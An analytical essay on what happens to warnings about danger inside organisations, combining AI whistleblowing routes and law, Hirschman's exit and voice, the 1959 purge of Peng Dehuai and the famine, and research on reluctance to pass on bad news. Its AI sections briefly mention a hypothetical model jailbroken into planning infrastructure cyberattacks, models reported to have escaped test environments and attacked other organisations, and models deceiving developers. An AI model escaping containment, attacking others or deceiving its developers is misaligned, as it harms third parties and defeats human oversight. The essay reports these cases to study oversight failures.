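# What happens to bad news about AI risk inside organisations that punish dissent

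## What counts as a warning, and where an employee can take it

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The people who run those tests are usually the first to see a danger. Government departments that build or use AI have insiders in the same position. A warning is a report by one of these insiders that something their organisation does or plans is more dangerous than its leaders assume. It helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

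Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case. A routine safety test finds that a model, with a bit of jailbreaking (phrasing requests to get past its safeguards), will plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. The company, which is racing its competitors, adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get round, and publicly misreports the test results. Suppose one engineer who ran the test believes the model is unsafe to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a similar worry from more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast.

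### The routes open to the engineer

Most warnings go first to a manager. This is sensible because an alarming result can come from a faulty test, and a manager can have someone rerun it by the next day. But the manager may also have promised the launch date, and probably writes the employee's performance review. A manager who rejects or ignores the warning can stop it from going further.

Employees can bypass their manager by writing to top executives, but the executives may still put the launch date first. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times report that The Straits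 Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

The engineer could also go to a safety committee. Many frontier AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out which severe risks to test for and what to do with the results, and have an internal group that checks the results against it. The group can ask for more tests or recommend holding the model back, but executives typically make the decision. Its members work for those executives, and a question about danger can turn into a long technical argument about whether a result crosses a threshold.

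The board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, but directors meet only a few times a year and know mostly what executives tell them. The California Legislature tried to address this in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk, send the person who reported a monthly update, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. But a company can finish testing a model and release it between two quarterly briefings, and anonymity offers little protection when only three people have seen the test result.

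Outside the company, a regulator can demand documents and seek penalties if the law gives it those powers. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, and the act provides no power to halt a release. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer outside a test, so the developer would not have to report the engineer's result under this rule. The state might well hear of it first from an employee. That employee would take a legal risk as well as a professional one, because the law protects disclosing company secrets only if the recipient, the danger and the employee's own job all meet the statute's terms.

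Legislators can call hearings and change the law, though this is more likely to affect future models than current ones. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A city council can give such testimony an audience, but it has very little influence over how companies in San Francisco train their models, and the witness gives up any chance of staying anonymous.

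A journalist cannot compel anyone to act, but can tell everyone at once, including the directors and regulators whom the engineer could not reach. The engineer also has the least protection when going to the press. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would protect reports to government officials or inside the company but not, as Bullock and Arnold note, disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. Published details may also help an attacker. Staying anonymous reduces the risk to the source, but readers give the warning less weight because they cannot judge who is speaking.

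Finally, the engineer can resign. Leaving frees a person to speak, within whatever the exit contract allows, and shows colleagues that the worry was serious enough to give up a salary over. It also ends that person's access to the evidence. People often combine resigning with another route. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed.

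### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished resigning from all the other routes in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists had thought mostly about exit, where a bad firm loses customers and then either improves or goes out of business. Hirschman was interested in the cases where this fails.

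*The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (Labaree, 2021) traces the idea to a consulting job for the Nigerian railways. The railways had worked well enough until they faced more competition, and then they failed to improve. Hirschman argued that the shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have made the most trouble for management, had moved their goods to lorries. Public money covered the lost revenue, so managers hardly felt these departures, though they would have felt complaints.

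At an AI company, the engineers who worry most about a model are the most likely to quit over it, and they are also the people who would have objected at the next launch meeting. Their skills are in demand, so leaving is easy. With each departure, the remaining staff are, on average, a little more comfortable with the company's course. In an extract reprinted in the journal The Social Contract, Hirschman (1994) described voice as "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members go. He thought it typically American for dissatisfied people to leave and set up a place of their own rather than stay and fight. The founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI employees in 2021 fits this pattern rather well.

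Loyalty, in this scheme, is what keeps people in place when they could go. Labaree gives two reasons why it can be useful. It buys the organisation time to correct itself before it fails, and people who find it hard to leave have more reason to stay and fight. (They may also have more reason to keep their heads down, which is the weak point of the idea.)

The argument about exit has limits. Hirschman also held that a credible threat to leave gives voice much of its force, and a company that cannot easily replace its best safety testers has a motive to listen to them. A public resignation is also partly voice. Writing about hippies, Hirschman remarked that people who make their exit spectacular are closer to voice than those who leave quietly, and an essay in The Atlantic surely counts as spectacular.

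*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman, argues that leaders can be expected to respond to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and that the problem arises when leaving is possible but difficult. AI employees may be in this middle position, because they can easily find another job but can lose valuable shares by leaving. Their company would then have less reason to respond to them than if they were unable to leave or ready to quit at the first disagreement. Whether departures have actually reduced the number of critics at AI companies is an empirical question that Hirschman's argument cannot settle.

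### Why AI warnings are hard to handle

The engineer with the AI test result has much less to support a warning than an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge and can cite a building code and an agreed way to measure cracks.

To begin with, the danger often breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company in their example did anything illegal, even though it misreported its own tests. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, make a similar point about a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap in California: a large developer now faces a penalty if it breaks its published framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company writes the framework, and can rewrite it. Where no rule applies, the engineer and the manager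 are arguing about judgement, and the manager's judgement counts for more. (Whistleblower law has the same gap, since most of it protects reports of lawbreaking.)

The danger is also uncertain. A test result is evidence about what a model might do later, when used by people the engineer has never met. Experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote of a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". So a reasonable executive can listen to the warning and still disagree. The outcome may not settle the disagreement either. If a release carries a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, nineteen times out of twenty there is no disaster and the engineer looks like an alarmist, even though the estimate was right.

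Confidentiality also limits what an employee can say. Companies keep test results and safeguards secret, partly for good reason, because some of them would be useful to an attacker. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". An employee bound by such an agreement can't give the details that would make a warning credible without breaking the contract.

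Few outsiders can check the engineer's warning. An unreleased model is on the company's own servers, so outsiders can test it only with the company's permission. Bommasani and colleagues found that even for released models, companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so independent testers risk a ban or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for protection against both. Published information is also incomplete. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose, and the average was 47% for risks and 31% for what the developers do about them. A journalist or legislator who receives the warning will often have little to compare it with except the company's denial.

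All this helps a company that wants to suppress a warning. It also leaves an honest executive who rejected a warning for good reasons with no way to prove it.

### Silence, rejection and suppression

Suppose the model comes out and nobody outside the company has heard of any objection. There may have been no warning, either because nobody saw the danger or because someone saw it and kept quiet (self-censorship). The company may have heard a warning and rejected it on its merits, after someone with authority looked at the evidence, answered it and disagreed. That person may have been wrong, but a company that stopped for every warning would never release anything. Or someone may have suppressed a warning because it was unwelcome, by blocking it, watering it down or punishing its author.

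Protection from retaliation may encourage an employee to give a warning they would otherwise withhold, but it doesn't help when a committee weighs a warning fairly and misjudges it. In that case, the company needs better tests or a second opinion.

A warning has been suppressed if the organisation would have treated it differently had it been welcome. Suppose the manager sent the engineer's alarming test result back for three reruns and then kept it off the agenda, but would have filed a reassuring result at once. If both tests had the same number of runs and the same known flaws, the quality of the evidence cannot explain the difference. Extra scrutiny is fair when a result contradicts ten earlier ones, whichever way it points. The comparison must therefore hold the evidence and the stakes fixed, and vary only whether the leaders like the result.

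Brian Martin, who has written about the suppression of dissent in science since the early 1980s, applies much the same idea to the critic instead of the warning. In the "double standard test" one compares the treatment of the critic with that of peers whose performance is similar. Martin (2020), in *Has Squier been treated fairly?*, uses it on the case of Waney Squier, a British medical specialist who doubted the orthodox account of shaken baby syndrome and had to defend her conduct before the General Medical Council. Critics faulted Squier for commenting on biomechanics, which lay outside her expertise. A colleague who supported the mainstream view had done the same, and nobody criticised him. Martin adds four weaker signs:

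- the action against the critic follows soon after the critic speaks out;
- the people acting have far more power than the critic;
- they complain to an employer or a regulator and not to the critic;
- they avoid discussing the substance.

Martin claims only that the signs make suppression plausible and shift the burden of proof. Open admissions are rare, most people who punish a critic sincerely believe they are right to, and the account of Squier's treatment came mainly from Squier. In the earlier *Advice for dissident scholars*, Martin also allows that a lost promotion may be due to bad luck rather than suppression or a fair decision.

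SB 53 contains a legal version of the test, which again applies to the person. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must first show that retaliation for a protected report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Proving what would have happened without the retaliation is the hard part, and it falls to the company, which holds the records.

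The question can leave us far from certain about a real warning, as the emails at OpenAI show. The executives reportedly responded about the schedule, not about whether the monitoring was good enough. An email saying that the monitoring was fine and the tests could go faster would presumably have been received better. This suggests suppression, but only weakly, because the executives may have weighed the risk and thought it acceptable, and the report describes the two employees as ignored, not punished. The models' later escape suggests that the employees were right to worry, but it isn't evidence of why the executives turned them down.

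## The purge of Peng Dehuai and what followed

The emails at OpenAI leave us guessing why the executives said no. The case of Peng Dehuai leaves less to guess, because one of the leaders who condemned Peng later conceded, in front of thousands of officials, that much of the warning had been accurate. Peng was China's defence minister. In July 1959 he wrote privately to Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, about the damage that a new economic policy was doing. Within five weeks the party had condemned him as the head of a conspiracy, and over the next two years millions of people starved. (The party had powers over its members that no company has over its staff, which limits how far the case carries over.)

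### Harvests that existed only on paper

The policy was the Great Leap Forward. In November 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years, and in 1958 the party merged farms into huge communes, fed peasants in canteens and put many of them to work making steel. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that about 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958.

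Officials who wanted a slower pace were already in trouble. At a series of conferences in 1958 Mao attacked the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun for "rightist conservatism", and both publicly confessed their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious party leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, a loud supporter of the Leap, joined the Politburo.

The record claims began in June 1958, when village officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes a hectare. Ten days later Hubei claimed more than twice as much, and by late September Qinghai claimed 8,585 jin per mu. The press celebrated each new record as a "sputnik", after the Soviet satellite. The highest claim for rice came from Guangdong and was 60,437 jin per mu, or 45 kilograms from every square metre of paddy.

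All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' table overstated their 1958 harvest. Jilin exaggerated least, reporting 13.4% more than the true figure. Sichuan reported double its true harvest, and Shandong roughly four times. Leaders in Beijing knew that the numbers were padded and tried to correct for it. Fan and colleagues cite *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, for a report that Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, sent Mao in November 1958. Tan allowed for exaggeration but underestimated how large it was. He estimated the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million, but a later recalculation put it at 200 million.

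Beijing had few ways to check what it was told. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers reported triumphs, and local officials stage-managed leaders' visits. The director of the national statistics bureau, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the real figures privately in case the central government asked for them.

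Peng, who had begged for food as a boy, toured the countryside that autumn. In Gansu he found ripe crops dying in the fields because the young men were away tending backyard furnaces. He asked an old peasant why nobody was bringing in the harvest. The man replied that "one cannot stand up against this storm" unless the central leadership sent down some great comrade. In Hunan, his home province, Peng found serious food shortages, hungry children and boastful officials.

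### The meeting at Lushan

By the summer of 1959 the leadership had started to retreat from the Leap. In December 1958 it had quietly decided to reverse some of the Leap's policies, and in the spring it made commune officials return property they had taken from the villages. When the leaders met in July at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, most of them expected the retreat to continue. Mao opened the meeting by inviting criticism and promised not to brand anyone a rightist for it. Peng, just back from seven weeks in the Soviet bloc, had planned to stay away, but Mao had telephoned and asked him to come. Li Rui, then one of Mao's secretaries, recalled in Time's *No Dissent* that the mood was upbeat at first. Mao had even written poems for senior colleagues, and Li expected the Central Committee to amend the radical policies.

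In the group discussions, Peng said that everyone shared responsibility for the mistakes, "including Comrade Mao Zedong". He also implied that many senior colleagues were cowards. Several people, including Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan, encouraged him to tell Mao his views in person. Peng went to Mao's quarters on the night of 13 July, found him asleep, and wrote a letter instead.

The letter, which Mao received the next morning, was mild. Peng did not deny the Leap's "great achievement". He complained of false harvest reports, useless steel from the backyard furnaces and "rather large losses", and blamed "petty bourgeois fanaticism". Fan and colleagues point out that the letter did not mention famine, whereas Li writes that Peng and his allies gave "warnings of looming famine". Both may be right, since people said more in the meetings than Peng put on paper. But anyone who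 read only the letter would have learned that officials were lying and wasting resources, not that people were starving. Peng had hesitated to air all his criticisms, which probably weakened the warning before Mao read it.

By 17 July Mao had circulated the letter to the whole meeting and asked for comments. Peng had meant to persuade only Mao, but now every colleague had to take a position on the letter.

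Mao himself replied on 23 July in a rambling speech that strangely mixed concession and menace (Mao, 1959, *Speech At The Lushan Conference*). He began by complaining of sleeplessness and advising comrades to listen to bad news as well as good. He admitted that vegetables, soap and hair-grips had run short and that officials had helped themselves to peasants' pigs and cabbages. He called the seizures "quite wrong" and said that the party had stopped them within about a month. He answered the charge of petty bourgeois fanaticism by saying that 350 million people, most of them poor peasants, had wanted the communes.

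Mao then turned to the critics. He said they were not rightists, but were "still thirty kilometres away from the rightists". If the press reported nothing but failures, he said, the state would collapse and would deserve to, and he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants to overthrow the government. If the army would not follow him, he would raise another one. "But I think the Liberation Army would follow me," he added. Peng was the minister in charge of that army. After this speech, anyone who agreed with Peng about steel would be siding with him against Mao.

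Mao told the meeting that he had learned to "listen for one or two weeks and then counter-attack", which casts doubt on the friendly opening. The speech alone doesn't show whether the invitation to criticise was a trap from the start. Mao had also criticised himself over the steel campaign, so he could equally have lost his temper and boasted of a plan afterwards.

The Central Committee met at Lushan from 2 to 16 August and passed a resolution against an "anti-Party clique" led by Peng. The other supposed members were Huang Kecheng, the army's chief of staff, Zhang Wentian, a deputy foreign minister, and Zhou Xiaozhou. All three lost their posts, and by some accounts the party also sent them to re-education through labour. Li Rui refused to denounce Peng, and the party expelled him and sent him to a labour camp.

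In September Peng gave way and wrote a second letter. Mao (1959), in *Comment On P’eng Te-huai’s Letter Of 9 September*, welcomed it "warmly" and ordered copies for party organisations at every level down to the branches, so officials who had never seen Peng's criticism could read that he had given way. Lin Biao took over the defence ministry eight days after the letter. Peng formally kept his seat on the Central Committee, according to an editors' note to Mao's *On Inner-Party Struggle*, but had no further part in the leadership. Red Guards arrested him in 1966 during the Cultural Revolution, a court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1970, and he died in prison four years later.

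### How a letter about policy became a plot

Peng was a member of the Politburo, so his accusers needed a reason why he should not have written to the chairman. They said he led a faction and had colluded with a foreign power. He had discussed his views with colleagues before writing, as most sensible people would, and his accusers later used those conversations as evidence of a clique. He had also met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in May and written the letter in July, and according to a history page from San José State University, the Soviets were criticising the Leap at about the same time. In September Mao accused Peng and the others of colluding with a foreign country behind China's back.

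Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, found too little evidence to assess the claim that Peng's activities were tied to foreign subversion. They quote the historian Roderick MacFarquhar, who thought Peng "almost certainly blameless" because plotting with a foreigner over domestic policy would have been so out of character. They also doubt another charge, that Peng had led the official Gao Gang's earlier challenge to the leadership. Gao seems to have won Peng's tacit support only by persuading him that Mao approved.

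Whatever its merits, the charge shifted the argument from steel and grain to Peng's motives. Being right about steel and grain could no longer win it for him, because a plotter would also pick real grievances to exploit.

People who shared Peng's doubts went along with the purge for several reasons. Zhou Enlai, who had confessed to the same sort of caution only a year earlier, was unusually harsh towards Peng. In his speech Mao named Zhou as an example of those who had once wavered but "have now stood firm", and expected Chen Yun to do the same. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, had an old grudge because Gao had wanted Liu's job. Many generals resented Peng for helping Mao push out a popular marshal, Liu Bocheng, in 1958. Mao's threat to raise a new army also made it difficult to stay neutral.

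Some may simply have disagreed with Peng. In one reading of the debate, he wanted the party to withdraw from its rural programmes at once, which his colleagues thought politically suicidal. All this is inference from what people had at stake, since nobody at Lushan had much reason to record their private motives.

### The campaign and the famine

Immediately after Lushan, Mao launched the Anti-Right Deviation Struggle, a campaign against "right opportunism" inside the party. By the party's own count in 1962, it had purged or penalised more than 3 million members. It targeted the officials who counted the grain, whereas a campaign in 1957 had hit more than 550,000 people, mainly intellectuals and critics outside the party.

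Fan and colleagues write that Peng's fate scared local officials, who went on reporting high yields and covered up the deaths. This fits a chilling effect, in which people stay silent after seeing a critic punished. Peng was a marshal who had commanded China's forces in Korea, so a county secretary had little reason to expect gentler treatment.

The Leap regained speed. More than 23 million rural workers moved to the cities in 1959 and 1960. The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the previous year's, yet the state took either 10% or 14.5% more grain from the countryside (Fan and colleagues' draft gives both figures). The historian Maurice Meisner, however, argued that Mao must have known how many leaders shared Peng's criticisms, and could not have commanded enough support to keep the radical policies going for long.

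| Year | Grain harvest | Grain trade | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | about 200 million tons | about 2.9 million tons exported | about 1 million |
| 1959 | down 15% | 4.16 million tons exported | 4.08 million |
| 1960 | down more than 15% again | about 2.7 million tons exported | 10.12 million |
| 1961 | begins to recover | 5.81 million tons imported | 2.12 million |

These figures come from Fan and colleagues, who count deaths above the average rate for 1955 to 1957. Their total is low compared with other estimates. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) cite estimates ranging from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. The sequence of events is less disputed. The state collected its grain around November 1959, the villages ran out of food early in the new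 year, and death rates were highest in the spring of 1960.

At least a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960, but Mao learned of it only on 24 October 1960. Local leaders had persecuted peasants who resisted the grain collections, stopped refugees from leaving and done all they could to keep the news from getting out. Mao then asked even his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, which suggests he no longer trusted what colleagues told him. Liu Shaoqi spent two months of early 1961 in his native Hunan and came back convinced that the famine was real.

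The government could act once it accepted this. In 1961 it cut procurement, imported grain, and sent millions of workers back to their villages. Deaths fell by nearly four fifths in one year, even though the countryside as a whole had less grain left to eat than at any time since 1958.

### What Liu Shaoqi admitted in 1962

In January 1962 more than 7,000 officials gathered in Beijing to review the disaster. Liu blamed it 30% on nature and 70% on human error. On 27 January he also said that quite a few of the things in Peng's letter were "actually factually correct", and that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman. But he called the purge "entirely necessary", saying that Peng had a clique and foreign connections and had plotted to take over the party.

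Liu went further, saying that other people had made the same complaints as Peng about the steel drive, the canteens and the communes, and "had a right to say these things" because they belonged to no clique. Mao interjected that they had no foreign connections either. Yang Xianzhen, a party theorist who had worked under Liu for years, later summed up the doctrine for colleagues by saying that these statements were attacks on the party when Peng made them but not when somebody else did.

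This is close to an official admission of the double standard that Martin looks for when a critic claims suppression, since people who said the same things were treated differently. Liu's defence was that Peng really was different, but that fails if the charges against Peng were false, as Schoenhals and Stone think several of them probably were.

The party cut the passage from Liu's *Selected Works*, so Schoenhals and Stone took it from a 1967 booklet by Red Guards who wanted to discredit Liu. The Red Guards had no obvious reason to invent Liu's agreement with Mao about Peng, though they would have been willing to doctor a text. A short extract that had circulated abroad since 1967 also suggests that the passage is genuine. Schoenhals and Stone also warn against reading the speech as a sincere verdict. Liu needed Mao's support for a change of course, and he also needed the officials who had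 criticised the Leap. The distinction between Peng and everyone else served both purposes, and it left Peng in disgrace until the party rehabilitated him in 1978, four years after his death.

### Careers and quotas

Officials may have taken too much grain because they feared Peng's fate, but some may also have hoped for promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternates, one rung below. Full members had much greater privileges and power but little prospect of rising further, so alternates had more to gain by impressing Beijing. Excessive grain procurement, the paper's measure of radicalism, was about 3% higher under alternates, which Kung and Chen associate with 1.11 extra deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone explained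 16.83% of the excess death rate.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) followed this up with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off on the assumption that they are otherwise much alike. The gap in procurement between officials just above and just below the line for full membership was three times the average gap between all those above the line and all those below it. Kung suggests that Mao had promoted a few low-ranking radicals just before the Leap to show the rest that zeal could be rewarded.

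*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), an expression of concern by the editors of the American Political Science Review, says the 2011 article may contain misreported model specifications and wrongly compiled indicators that "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are no longer available, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. Ambition may well have mattered, but the argument should not rely on the 16.83% figure.

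Meng and colleagues offer an explanation that does not centre on ambition or fear. They begin with a puzzle about the food supply. Using data from 19 provinces, they calculate that the average person needed about 804 calories a day to stay alive. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still held about 2,329 calories a day for each rural inhabitant. So there was enough food on average, and people starved because it was in the wrong places. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per head. The same pattern appears among 511 counties when they replace the official death figures with the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census.

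They attribute this to the quota system. The state tried to take everything above what a region needed for food and seed, and it set the amount in advance from past harvests. In a hypothetical example, two regions each need 100 units of grain to survive. The rich one expects to grow 200 and owes the state 100, while the poor one expects 120 and owes 20. If both harvests fall by 15%, the rich region grows 170, hands over 100 and keeps 70. The poor region grows 102, hands over 20 and keeps 82. The rich region starves first, even if nobody lies or acts out of fear.

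Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43% of famine deaths. They also add an index of how radically each province had pursued the Leap, which contributes almost nothing. The index combines cuts in grain acreage, growth in steel output, canteen membership, the size of the 1957 purges and the date of the Communist takeover. It doesn't measure the purges that followed Lushan, so it provides little evidence about their effect.

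Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not always so rigid. After the floods of 1954, Hubei's procurement fell from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons, and the province received emergency grain. The system responded again in 1961. Bad harvests failed to bring relief only in 1959 and 1960, so something besides the rules must have changed. They add that from 1958 procurement was based on the estimated harvest for the coming year, so inflated claims directly affected the quotas. Meng and colleagues themselves blame part of the rigidity on "political tensions" that made communication difficult. The quota and fear explanations therefore overlap, and the 32 to 43% can't simply be subtracted from whatever share belongs to the purge.

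### How much Mao knew

Mao knew a good deal before he read Peng's letter. He accepted at Lushan that the boasting about harvests had to stop. In his speech he described peasants who had refused to talk to visiting officials and served them only sweet potato gruel. It is harder to establish what he knew about mass death in the following year.

Fan and colleagues try to infer who knew about the famine from how grain moved. After 1958 Beijing still decided how much grain each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. Fan and colleagues reason that if a government knows about a famine, the grain it controls should flow towards it. Their data cover the provinces from 1954 to 1966. Provincial officials did sell more grain back to the worst-hit areas, in 1959 or even earlier. Beijing did not reduce its demands on the worst-hit provinces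 until 1961, and in 1959 it took more from those whose harvests had fallen furthest. They conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine but Beijing did not.

The first half of this is persuasive. The second half assumes that Beijing would have helped had it known about the famine. But the grain figures would look the same if Beijing had heard about the famine and disbelieved it, or had put the cities and exports first. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that peasants were the party's base, that mass death threatened Mao's own position, and that he eventually reversed course. These are reasonable points about motive, but they don't show what he had been told.

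According to a footnote in the same draft, a few local officials did report grain shortages to the centre in 1959. The centre expressed concern and asked them to find their own solutions. Some months later the same officials reported that the problem was under control, when the famine had grown worse. They had learned from Beijing's response not to send bad news again. After Lushan, an official who reported a famine was also implying that Peng had been right.

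Fan and colleagues think that the centre didn't know about the famine until the end of 1960, but Meng and colleagues date its first systematic response to that summer. Mao may therefore have already known there was a famine when the news from Xinyang reached him in the autumn, and learned from it only how bad the famine was.

### Whether the purge prolonged the famine

The famine began before the purge. The false reports, the punishment of cautious officials and the first deaths all date from 1958, as does Mao's proposal to plant less grain because China supposedly had too much. Sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, and most of the 1959 crops would have been planted before Peng wrote his letter. The quotas were also largely in place by then, since the state set them at the beginning of the year.

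In 1981 the party made the stronger claim that the purge, which it called "entirely wrong", had cut short an effort to correct the errors of the Great Leap Forward. That verdict suited Deng Xiaoping's new leadership, which had just rehabilitated Peng. But Liu Shaoqi had also said in 1962, while defending the purge, that the leaders at Lushan were discussing how to correct the mistakes when Peng's letter arrived.

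Li Rui is the main witness for Lushan as a turning point. Li's *Lushan meeting factual record* (1989) draws on personal experience and party documents, which makes it valuable on what happened at the meeting, though Li had suffered for siding with Peng and was not neutral. The material that Fan and colleagues take from Yang Jisheng suggests that the problem began earlier, since false figures had misled Beijing eight months before the meeting. MacFarquhar's verdict concerns whether Peng was guilty and does not settle what effect the purge had. Li's and Yang's accounts are compatible if the lying began in 1958 and the purge removed the best chance of ending it.

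According to Meng and colleagues, the state's share of the grain harvest rose by about 28% between 1958 and 1959. Taking the same tonnage from a harvest 15% smaller would have raised the share by about 18%. Fixed quotas would therefore explain most of the increase, but the state also took more grain in absolute terms. That could be because targets were based on inflated 1958 harvest figures or because officials were anxious to look loyal that November, and the national totals aren't enough to tell which.

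The timing of the deaths limits how many the purge could have caused. On Fan and colleagues' figures, about three quarters of the deaths from 1959 to 1961 came in the last two of those years. Many of these would have happened anyway, given the failed harvest and the quotas. The purge most plausibly added to them by delaying large-scale relief, which came only in 1961, although deaths had peaked by the spring of 1960. None of these studies compares places where the campaign against "right opportunism" was fierce with places where it was mild, before and after August 1959, as they would need to do to measure the purge's effect.

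The purge probably made the famine longer and deadlier, though nobody has measured by how much. If the leaders were already retreating from the Leap in early July, Peng's letter may have left China worse off than silence would have, because Mao could no longer continue the retreat without admitting that Peng was right.

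## Why warnings go unspoken or lose force on the way up

The county officials who hid China's famine had seen a marshal purged for complaining. Most people who keep bad news from their superiors have seen nothing so frightening, and many work for managers who sincerely want to hear it. Two ordinary processes can still keep a warning from the top. People may censor themselves, either by withholding the warning or by softening it. If someone does give a warning, it can also get weaker each time a manager passes it on.

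### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people hesitate to give bad news even to a stranger, about something they did not cause. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. Each of 36 participants was busy with a dummy task when an experimenter came in looking for someone else, who had to call home for either good news or bad news. The experimenters left, and their accomplice walked in as the missing person. All but one of the participants mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said that it was good, but only 26% said so when it was bad, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

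Rosen and Tesser called people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. In a 1972 follow-up, participants took a message for one of two people in a waiting room, then met either that person or the other one. When they met the other person, 85% said what kind of news had come. When they met the person the message was for, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If offices work the same way, employees will readily tell colleagues about a worrying test result but be less likely to tell the executive whose launch it threatens.

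The reluctance to pass on bad news also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important.

Psychologists disagree about whether people withhold bad news to protect themselves or the recipient. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) found that earlier studies mostly attributed the reluctance to people not wanting the recipient to dislike them. But those studies mostly used strangers. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students imagined knowing that a close friend had failed an exam needed to graduate. Their reluctance to tell the friend averaged 5.4 on a seven-point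 scale, compared with 2.3 when the friend had passed, and fear of upsetting the friend predicted it much better than fear of blame. An engineer probably worries less about upsetting a chief executive than a student does about upsetting a close friend.

People who deliver bad news have some reason to fear being disliked for it. In experiments described by the British Psychological Society, people who imagined getting a bad biopsy result disliked the nurse who told them, but not a second nurse who was there to book the next appointment. The effect was stronger when the news was unexpected.

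A clear duty to report may help people pass on bad news. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers with explicit instructions to pass on budget decisions, and the students tended to deliver bad news face to face. However, they were telling subordinates rather than a boss.

### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them had at least once felt unable to raise something important with their bosses. Some had kept quiet about a colleague's incompetence, others about pay, ethics or the way the organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said staff generally told the project directors nothing when there were "holes in the research process".

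Only 22.5% mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. More feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer" (30%) or damaging a relationship they relied on (27.5%), and 25% thought that speaking up would make no difference. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label does lasting harm because coworkers interpret everything the person says in light of it and stop cooperating. The person's work then suffers, which seems to confirm the label. A law against dismissing whistleblowers does little to prevent labelling, protect relationships or convince people that speaking up will make a difference.

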